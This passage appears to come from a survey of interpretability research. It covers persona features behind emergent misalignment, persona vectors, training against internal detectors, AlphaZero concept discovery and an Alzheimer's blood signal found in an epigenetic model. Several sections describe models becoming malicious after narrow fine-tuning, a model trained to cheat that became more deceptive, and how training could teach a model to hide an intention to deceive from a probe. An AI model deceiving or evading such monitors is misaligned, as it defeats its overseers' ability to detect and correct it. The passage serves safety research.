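3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
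4. They read the passages that most strongly activated those ten.

The feature with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking. It responds to quotations from morally dubious people, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona feature. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting it suppressed misalignment almost completely in the model trained on insecure code, but only partly in the one trained on bad legal information. Steering strongly enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short.

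These results suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, one of many that the language model learned to imitate from its original training text. Strengthening that character is one way to make bad advice more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits. A reasoning model that OpenAI had rewarded for insecure code referred to its "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

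One character does not account for all of the unwanted behavior. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its accuracy, whereas a sarcasm feature made it less accurate. Wang and colleagues think that explaining how these features interact may require analyzing circuits.

It was also possible that the features only described a model that fine-tuning had already damaged. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It also compares intervening on these directions with intervening on random ones, since any large disturbance might change a model's behaviour.

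*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, so the character may come from ordinary human writing.

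Training on bad advice also weakens features that the original model relied on. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, the feature whose activation fell the most is especially active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models tested, and fewer than 1 per cent of answers were incoherent. But subtracting such features from the original model often did little to misalign it. OpenAI concluded that these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature drives it.

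### Warning before the behaviour changed

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, each totalling 6,000. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the examples (300) were bad. Misaligned answers first appeared at 25 per cent when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice, and at 75 per cent when they were insecure code. From 5 per cent up to those levels, the feature's higher activity was a warning sign in models that scored zero on the behavioural test.

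The feature was a similar warning sign in a GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored zero on the main test, but the feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. More specific tests then showed that the cheating model was more deceptive. For example, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. Better behavioural tests could therefore have caught this problem too, if someone had thought to run them.

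The team already knew what misbehaviour it was looking for when it found the toxic persona feature. To see how much this mattered, it ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so someone reading descriptions of those 100 might have become suspicious. But showing that a feature causes misbehaviour still requires some idea of which misbehaviour to test for.

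A monitor that tracks only one feature can also miss problems. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers sometimes made it incoherent and mildly malicious, with little rise in the toxic persona feature. Wang and colleagues think this was probably a different effect, but a developer would still want to know about it.

### How easily further training reversed it

Once developers know that a model has emergent misalignment, they can correct it with a little further training. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 120 examples of secure code, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it has nothing to do with programming.

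| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the toxic persona feature | Almost no misalignment after insecure code, but some left after bad legal advice |
| Adding back the assistant feature | Below 1 per cent in every misaligned model |
| Further training on secure code | 0.1 per cent after insecure code |
| Further training on correct health advice | 0.5 per cent after insecure code |

Further training was thus about as effective as the best steering, and it needs neither an autoencoder nor an intervention every time the model runs. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps.

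Filtering the data would prevent the problem, and Wang and colleagues advise developers to check data carefully near the end of training. But developers can only filter out bad examples they recognise, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In this case, knowledge of the model's internals helped more to detect and explain the fault than to remove it.

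### Persona vectors

Researchers can also choose a trait in advance and compute a direction for it, without searching through millions of features. Anthropic researchers introduced such directions, called persona vectors, in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, such as a tendency to flatter the user. From this it automatically produces two contrasting groups of activations, one with the trait and one without it, and subtracts their averages:

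v = average h (with the trait) − average h (without it)

Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's cancels what the two groups share. If flattering answers have average activations of (3, 1) and plain ones (1, 1), then v = (2, 0), where the second number is 0 because it is the same in both groups. Developers can monitor how far a model's activations lie along v, or subtract a multiple of v from them to suppress the trait.

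Researchers can also use the direction to assess a dataset before training on it. They measure how far the dataset's answers lie along v on average, then do the same for the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset averages 0.9 and the model 0.2, training on the dataset will probably push the model towards the trait. This comparison could reveal a problem spread over thousands of answers, none of which looks bad enough for a filter to remove.

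Other work supports the idea that activations recorded before training can help predict its effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning and could use them to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training and test questions. Without that similarity, measurements on the training data would be of little use for predicting behaviour elsewhere.

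Preventative steering stops a model from learning an unwanted trait, such as flattery, by adding the persona vector for that trait during training. Suppose the training answers contain one unit of flattery and the model starts at zero. Normally, training changes the weights until they supply that unit. If developers supply it themselves, the weights don't have to change in that respect, and the model returns to about zero when developers stop adding the vector after training. If developers subtracted a unit during training, the weights would have to supply two units to match the data, and the finished model would flatter more than one trained without steering.

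This calculation assumes that v contains only the trait. If the flattering answers used to compute v were also longer, adding it would also lengthen the model's answers during training, and the model might not learn to write answers as long as those in the data. Adding too much of v could also train the weights to counteract it. Developers therefore need to test other abilities after preventative steering, even though they no longer have to alter the finished model's activations.

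A related method removes unwanted directions during training so that the model has to learn the task without them. Neel Nanda reports in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) that this "seems to somewhat work".

### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire wants to extend this kind of control to everything a model learns. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, also from February 2026, gives the example of a model that trains on maths solutions written in pirate style. The model gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's method, which it calls intentional design, uses autoencoder features to break the change from each training example into parts, such as arithmetic, pirate speech and encouraging language, so that developers can choose which parts the model should learn.

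Deleting the pirate directions from each weight update, the obvious method, fails because the examples still reward pirate speech, so training produces it in another way. Goodfire's principle is to give the training process an acceptable alternative rather than fight it, and the company says it has algorithms that do this. For now, they work on fairly simple behaviours. Goodfire also concedes that developers could solve the pirate problem by writing the maths solutions in plain English, but its approach would let them correct what a model learns from each example without collecting new data.

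Goodfire's most detailed result concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights. One set of probes flags claims that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and other probes score its retractions and corrections. Training rewards the model for high scores.

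The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent, but most of this did not come from the model learning to make fewer mistakes:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions fix false claims directly | 13 |

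The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no further training, achieved a reduction of roughly 31 per cent. Training therefore helped, but much of the improvement came from the monitoring.

General ability declined only slightly. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it had not simply become evasive.

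Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The probes also did nearly 15 percentage points better at choosing the best of 256 attempted corrections than Gemma did when asked to rate its own attempts. Gemma's activations thus contained information about accuracy that was missing from its own ratings. However, Gemini had supplied the labels for training the probes and graded the final results, so any consistent mistake by Gemini could affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

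### Training on what the model would say if interrupted

Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens, the tool that reads words a model is disposed to say, led to a less direct way of changing a model's internals. If unspoken reasoning uses the same representations as speech, changing what a model would say about a situation might change how it reasons about it. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this with counterfactual reflection training. The researchers trained Claude to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, without training it on examples of ethical behaviour in the tasks themselves.

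Claude nevertheless behaved better when nobody interrupted it. The lens now showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" during ordinary tasks. To test whether these representations affected Claude's behavior, the researchers removed the directions for 63 related words. The trained model's score on a deception benchmark rose from 0.05 to 0.23, which reversed part of the improvement. The rest of the improvement must have come from representations that were not on the list or that the lens did not capture.

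This is a stronger example of design than the steering experiments because a theory of how the model reasons suggested a new training method, and the method worked. The researchers don't yet know how widely the method applies, or whether it can instil anything more specific than a general tendency to consider ethics.

### Can a detector survive being trained against?

Some AI safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". They worry that penalising what an internal detector finds will teach the model to evade the detector without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and the model represents an intention to deceive as (1, 0). A probe reads the first number, and training penalises high readings. Training can remove the intention, which gives (0, 0), or move it to (0, 1), where later layers can still use it. The probe reads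 zero in both cases, but in the second the model still deceives and the probe can no longer detect it.

For this reason, many of these researchers want to reserve interpretability for auditing, as a test that the model has never trained on. A commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out that developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and its internals. If they train on the internals as well, training will have influenced everything they could check.

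Prasad and colleagues reduced the danger by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model therefore could not raise its score by rearranging its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that misled the frozen copy, so the reward also depended on whether the text was readable and relevant. The probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which suggests that the model had not learned to evade them. But the team acknowledges that more training could change this. Hallucination is also an easier case than deliberate deception, because a model that deceives its overseers may be better at evading detection.

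Nanda replies that training usually finds the easiest solution. The detector has to be extremely robust if the model can do its task only by evading it, but if the model can do the task just as well in an acceptable way, the detector only has to make evasion harder than that. On this view, interpretability is most promising where a model could learn several different things from the same data, as in emergent misalignment, where it could learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general.

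He is more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe to detect a model's latest representations and then penalising those too. In the example, a new probe could find the intention to deceive in the second number. But after enough rounds, training might produce a representation that no probe can read.

Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute during training and keeping slower, more powerful ones for the final audit. This would help only if the slower tools could still catch a model that had learned to evade the first kind, and Goodfire accepts that its tools share some assumptions about how models represent concepts. A milder version of this problem could affect reflection training, even though that method never penalises the model for what a detector finds. After Claude has been trained to talk about honesty, finding "honest" in its activations becomes weaker evidence of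 good intentions.

Nanda also questions how much there is to lose, because he does not yet trust any lie detector based on a model's internals. He wants researchers to test which tools still work after which kinds of training before developers use these methods on their most capable models. The commenter feared that developers would instead adopt any method that appeared to stop cheating, unless someone had already shown that it taught models to hide their cheating. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for this, and that finding out how dangerous the methods are should be a high priority.

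## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

So far, researchers have reverse engineered networks mainly to check or correct them. If the argument for discovery is right, people should also be able to learn something new from a network that outperforms them. Chess is a good test of this because people have recorded their knowledge of the game for centuries, and computers now play it far better than any human.

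AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore lines (sequences of moves and replies) before AlphaZero chooses a move.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

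McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players already use. For each of about 100,000 positions from human games, they calculated a value for each concept, such as how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move. They then trained linear probes to predict these values from each layer of the network at different stages of its training.

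AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but the probes could recover many of the concepts at least in part. In many cases the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of a million training steps, then improved quickly. The network's estimate of the game's result depended first on material (the pieces each side has), and later also on mobility and king safety. AlphaZero settled on standard opening moves between about steps 25,000 and 60,000.

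Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, saw a similar order in games between versions of AlphaZero before he knew the other results. The version from step 16,000 misjudged exchanges of pieces and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. Later versions differed more in how well they judged attacks on the king.

These probes could only find concepts that the researchers had defined beforehand. Most stopped improving about halfway through the network, which left the later layers largely unexplained. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. This drop fits Olah's guess that models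 that outperform people use increasingly alien concepts. It could also mean that the early layers work out familiar facts about the position and the later ones just turn them into a move.

### From AlphaZero's choices to a direction

People can't label examples of concepts they don't have, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's own choices. They picked positions where the finished network and a slightly weaker version from earlier in its training preferred different moves, because the difference probably came from something AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, they compared the line the search preferred with lines it had explored and rated clearly worse.

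They assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because of some concept, and that the network represents this concept as a direction v in its activations. If the plan is to increase something, such as the activity of the pieces, the activations along the better line should lie further in that direction. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the better line and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of the worse one, the problem is:

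minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

When the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. As in a sparse autoencoder, minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, favours directions that involve few neurons. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best answer without getting stuck at a worse one. Because v = 0 also satisfies the inequality as written, in practice the inequality has to hold by some margin.

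Suppose a layer has three neurons and the margin is 1. After one move, the better line gives activations of (3, 1, 2) and the worse line gives (1, 1, 3), a difference of (2, 0, −1). After two moves, they give (4, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1), a difference of (2, 1, 0). The direction (0, 1, −1) separates the lines by 1 both times, and its absolute values add up to 2. The direction (0.5, 0, 0) also separates them by 1 both times, but its absolute values add up to 0.5, so the solver returns this direction and the concept is whatever the first neuron represents.

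The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 neurons, and one position provides at most a few dozen comparisons, so some direction will nearly always separate the lines, even if it means nothing in any other position. Finding a direction is therefore very weak evidence of a concept, and the method depends on how well it filters the candidate directions.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

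The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples:

1. Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They called these prototypes.
2. As a student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
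3. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Choosing students this way eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. In the reported examples from the remainder, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training to reach. But students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. They therefore seem to have learned about chess in general from the prototypes, as well as the one concept.

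The second filter tests whether the concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions along which the activations varied. They then tried to rebuild v from a limited number of these directions:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

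Both errors are squared distances. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The errors are then 0.64 and 0.36, so the novelty is 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive however many directions they used. This filter removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

This score measures novelty relative to recorded human games, which is not quite the same as novelty to grandmasters. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in games because opponents avoid the positions that call for it. The comparison also uses the internal representations of a network trained only on AlphaZero's games, and that network might represent those games in more detail than human ones.

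### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One of the surviving concepts appears in an opening position in which White has to choose a square for a bishop. The grandmaster moved it straight to e3, a natural choice. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king.

In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually count a queen as 9 points and a knight and a bishop together as 6, so they rarely make this exchange without an immediate reward. Here White just keeps developing pieces. White stands better because Black's king is exposed, but would be losing without the pawn on h6.

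In another position with the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn push in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans improve White's pieces, restrict the opponent's and exploit tactical weaknesses, but they concede that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept. Provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea, so they attribute the novelty to how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas.

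They also looked for known concepts that tend to occur in the same positions as the new one. This linked the new concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces. However, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier, more detailed version of the study, reports that the method linked 29 per cent of all possible pairs of concepts, so a single link doesn't narrow down a concept's meaning much.

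### Four champions, before and after

The earlier version also names the four grandmasters who took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All of them have held a world championship title. They worked at home in three phases:

1. For two hours, they solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each.
2. For one hour, they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles.
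3. For two hours, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments showed that the reasoning was wrong. Schut and colleagues anonymised the scores, so outsiders can't tell which grandmaster got which score.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
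|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47 per cent afterwards. They called some of the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and one move "something new".

### Other explanations for the improvement

With only four players, some of the improvement could be luck. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, equally well on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much an average is likely to vary by chance) of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits the 8-3-2 split and adds up to the 11 extra puzzles has a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard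 errors, not seven. This is still evidence of improvement, but chance is a more plausible explanation than the published figure implies.

The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set may still have been easier by chance. Practice could also have helped, since the players had already done one round and had about ten minutes or less for each difficult puzzle.

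The players may also have learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. A player who had seen a few such solutions might start to look for quiet, surprising moves in every puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves routinely. However, the network students also improved on positions unrelated to the concept they had studied, which is some reason to take the possibility seriously.

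A better experiment would have a second group study AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then take the same final test. If both groups improved equally, the players would have learned AlphaZero's style and not the specific concepts.

Choosing AlphaZero's move also does not always mean playing better. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero made a pawn move that forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that Black could have kept playing without risk and waited for a mistake, and called the move "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero trained against an equally strong opponent, and its training did not reward draws that are difficult for the other side more than easy ones.

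Some of AlphaZero's moves also work only because its search can calculate so much. In another puzzle, it allowed a dangerous attack on its king because it had seen a tactical answer several moves ahead. The grandmaster admired the idea but said it was hard to spot. A player who learned to allow such attacks but couldn't find the answers might lose more games.

### Directions without circuits

The method explains much less of how the network works than the work on modular addition did. It finds a direction in AlphaZero's activations that separates lines of play it preferred from lines it rejected, but it doesn't show how earlier layers compute that direction or how later layers use it to choose a move. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* reports that adding a small amount of a concept's direction to the activations helped the network solve more puzzles on that theme. But that experiment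 used concepts that people had already labelled, so it doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses the directions found for new concepts.

It is also unclear how much studying AlphaZero's internals helped the grandmasters learn. They saw only positions, moves and lines, all of which AlphaZero outputs. Schut and colleagues used the directions to choose and group the puzzles. They could have tested whether this mattered by giving other players puzzles chosen only because the finished network and its weaker version disagreed. People had already learned from AlphaZero's play without studying its internals, and Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019) analyses some of its characteristic plans in detail. Go players have also improved by adopting unconventional ideas from AlphaGo's play, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

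Other researchers have come closer to identifying a mechanism in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that in difficult tactical positions, the network represents later moves and uses them to choose its next one. Altering the activations on the squares where those later moves would land changed the network's choice far more than altering the activations on most other squares. The researchers could not determine exactly what algorithm the network follows or whether it compares several lines of play.

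A follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), argues that learned preferences can override this look-ahead. A researcher who found the look-ahead circuit would therefore still have to work out when it determines the move. This work explains more about how a network plays than the AlphaZero study does, but it teaches people less about chess, because chess players already know to look ahead.

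Researchers have tried other ways to extract teachable knowledge. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) reports interpretable features related to a chess network's plans. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), Zhou, Tang and colleagues extracted patterns of interaction between stones from a Go network's estimate of who is winning, for people to study.

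The same approach could be useful for safety. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects it to the problem of finding out what a superhuman system knows when people can't label the right answers. An auditor might compare pairs of a model's choices, as Schut and colleagues did, without naming the concept first. But the filters for novelty and usefulness would need to change, because a harmful concept might be familiar, and an auditor would have no reason to require it to be useful.

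### Asking a model that can talk

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can try to explain themselves. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability for agentic interpretability, in which a model actively helps a person understand it over a long conversation. The model tracks what the person knows and finds confusing, and uses this to decide what to explain next. They contrast this with inspective interpretability, which examines the model's internals. Been Kim, the first author, also worked on both AlphaZero studies.

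One example is an imagined version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a new word for a concept the player lacks, and set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone. The player could also ask why a different move fails. The grandmasters in the real study couldn't ask questions, because they had only AlphaZero's written lines. Researchers could test the lesson by checking whether the player recognises the concept in new positions, or whether the player's rating rises.

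In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) built a small part of this for ordinary language models. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word's encoding, using examples of a behaviour such as flattery or giving short answers. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the answer, they replaced the word in a prompt with the model's explanation and measured whether it produced the same behaviour.

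Sometimes the model offered a synonym that works for machines but makes no sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a new word that stood for single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking for "a lack answer" made its answers much shorter. An explanation can therefore pass this test without a person learning anything from it.

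A model's account of itself may also be wrong. Kim and colleagues write that "models do not know why they behave as they do", much as people can speak their first language fluently without being able to state its grammar. They accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour, and that inspecting a model's internals may be better when it could be deceptive. They also suggest that researchers combine the two by questioning a model while changing its activations, then checking whether its explanations match the effects.

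*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scored explanations of chess moves by whether their ideas carried over to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly poorly, often because they described superficial features of the board. Press and Golubev then had the same models look for properties that appear in the continuation of one move but not of another. This nearly tripled the average score, and it also worked in Go, draughts and shogi. Like Schut and colleagues' method, theirs learns from pairs of better and worse lines, but it doesn't need the chess engine's activations.

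### When a written answer is enough

Mathematics is the strongest case for simply asking a model what it has found instead of reverse engineering it. AI models can now write proofs of new mathematical results, some in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians can verify these proofs without trusting the model or studying its activations, and can learn the methods by reading them.

A proof doesn't show how the model chose one method over another. If the model has developed a better sense of which approaches are promising, that knowledge may not appear in any of its proofs. People could ask the model, but its answer might be plausible but wrong. Schut and colleagues looked for this kind of knowledge in AlphaZero. Anyone can read AlphaZero's moves, but its reasons for preferring them are much harder to recover.

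The case for examining a model's internals is stronger when the model has no language, as with AlphaZero and many models trained on biological data. A language model can comment on such a model's outputs, but it has no special access to what that model has learned. Examining the internals also matters more when a model's answers are hard to check. Players can test a chess move by playing on, and a computer can check a formal proof, but a medical prediction may take years to confirm and may be based on a coincidence in the data.

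## A blood signal for Alzheimer's disease found inside an epigenetic model

In January 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models of brain disease, reported a new kind of blood signal for Alzheimer's disease. They found it by studying the internals of a model Prima Mente had trained. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse engineering a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks.

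### Fragments of DNA in the blood

When cells die, enzymes cut up their DNA and some of the pieces enter the blood, where they are called cell-free DNA. Most of it normally comes from white blood cells, but damaged organs also contribute, so a blood sample may contain DNA from dying brain cells. Half of the pieces disappear within about 15 to 30 minutes, so a sample reflects recent cell death.

Methylation is one clue to a fragment's origin. Cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to some of the letters in their DNA. These tags help determine which genes a cell uses without changing the DNA sequence, which is why biologists call them epigenetic. A neuron and a white blood cell from the same person have nearly the same sequence but different patterns of tags.

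Another clue is the fragment's length, measured in base pairs, the paired letters of the DNA double helix. Inside a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein, and enzymes cut most easily in the exposed stretches between spools. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* that about 146 base pairs wind around each spool and another 20 or so link it to the next. The most common fragment is therefore about 166 base pairs long (Goodfire uses 147 and 167 instead of 146 and 166). If a fragment is much shorter than 147 base pairs, an enzyme has cut into DNA that the spool normally protects.

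### The model and its classifier

Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights in its largest version. The company trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, where each token is either one letter or a sign that a letter carries a methyl group. Pleiades first learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, and then to reconstruct sequences.

Prima Mente trained a second network, a classifier, on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. The company used only DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. Pleiades turns each fragment into a list of activations. The classifier combines the lists within each region, then combines the regions into one list for each person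 and predicts whether they have the disease.

The samples contained more than 30 billion fragments, but they came from only 81 people, each with one diagnosis. The dataset therefore has only 81 examples for learning what distinguishes patients from healthy people.

The test set was 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. They differed from the first group in age, in diagnostic method, and possibly in how their samples were collected and sequenced.

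### Nine features that follow length

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. It is unsurprising that Pleiades represents length and methylation, since its input includes every letter and methyl tag.

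To find out what information the classifier used, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied gradient attribution. This method estimates each feature's contribution to a prediction by multiplying the feature's activation by the rate at which the prediction changes with that activation. For example, if a feature has an activation of 3 and the Alzheimer's score rises at a rate of 0.2 per unit of activation at that point, the feature's estimated contribution is 0.6.

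Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

Liu and colleagues report that fragments with less methylation are generally shorter, so a feature that correlates with fragment length could also carry information about methylation. The feature's gradient attribution score would include the effects of both.

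### The curve of lengths

The researchers also looked at how Pleiades represents fragment length. They plotted fragments along the three directions in which its activations varied most, and the fragments fell along a U-shaped curve in order of length.

A curve makes some distinctions easier for later parts of the network. If the lengths lay along a straight line, any weighted sum of the activations would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat as fragments got longer. On a U-shaped curve, the weighted sum that measures height is large at both ends and small in the middle, so it can separate medium fragments from both short and long ones.

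Goodfire measured how sharply the curve bends and found that certain fragment lengths stood out, including some with a known biological meaning. Its results section puts the gentlest bend near 167 base pairs, but its discussion contradicts this by describing peaks in the bending at 147 and 167. Either pattern could arise without a connection to disease, because fragments of about 167 base pairs are the most common and Pleiades was trained on them most. Goodfire used the lengths that stood out mainly to decide what to measure next.

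### A simpler classifier

The next step was to test fragment length without Pleiades:

1. The researchers calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than 147 base pairs, for each of 354 regions. This gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidates.
2. Within each person, they replaced each value with its rank among the regions. If one laboratory's procedure shortened every fragment by five base pairs, the ranks of the medians would stay the same.
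3. They drew 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the measures that passed selection in at least 90 of them. Eleven did.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the 11 measures into a probability of disease.

The share of unusually short fragments appeared disproportionately often among the 11, and the regions came from both brain and immune cell types.

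Goodfire calls this distilling the model, but it chose the measures for how well they separated patients from healthy people rather than how well they reproduced Pleiades's predictions. The regression therefore tests whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, and provides much less evidence about whether Pleiades combines lengths in the same way.

### What 25 people can establish

Goodfire reports its results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure Google DeepMind's team used for its probes. The curve plots the share of patients a test catches against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a positive result changes. The area under the curve is the chance that the test ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

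| Information used | AUROC | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Final classifier on a Parkinson's disease dataset | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

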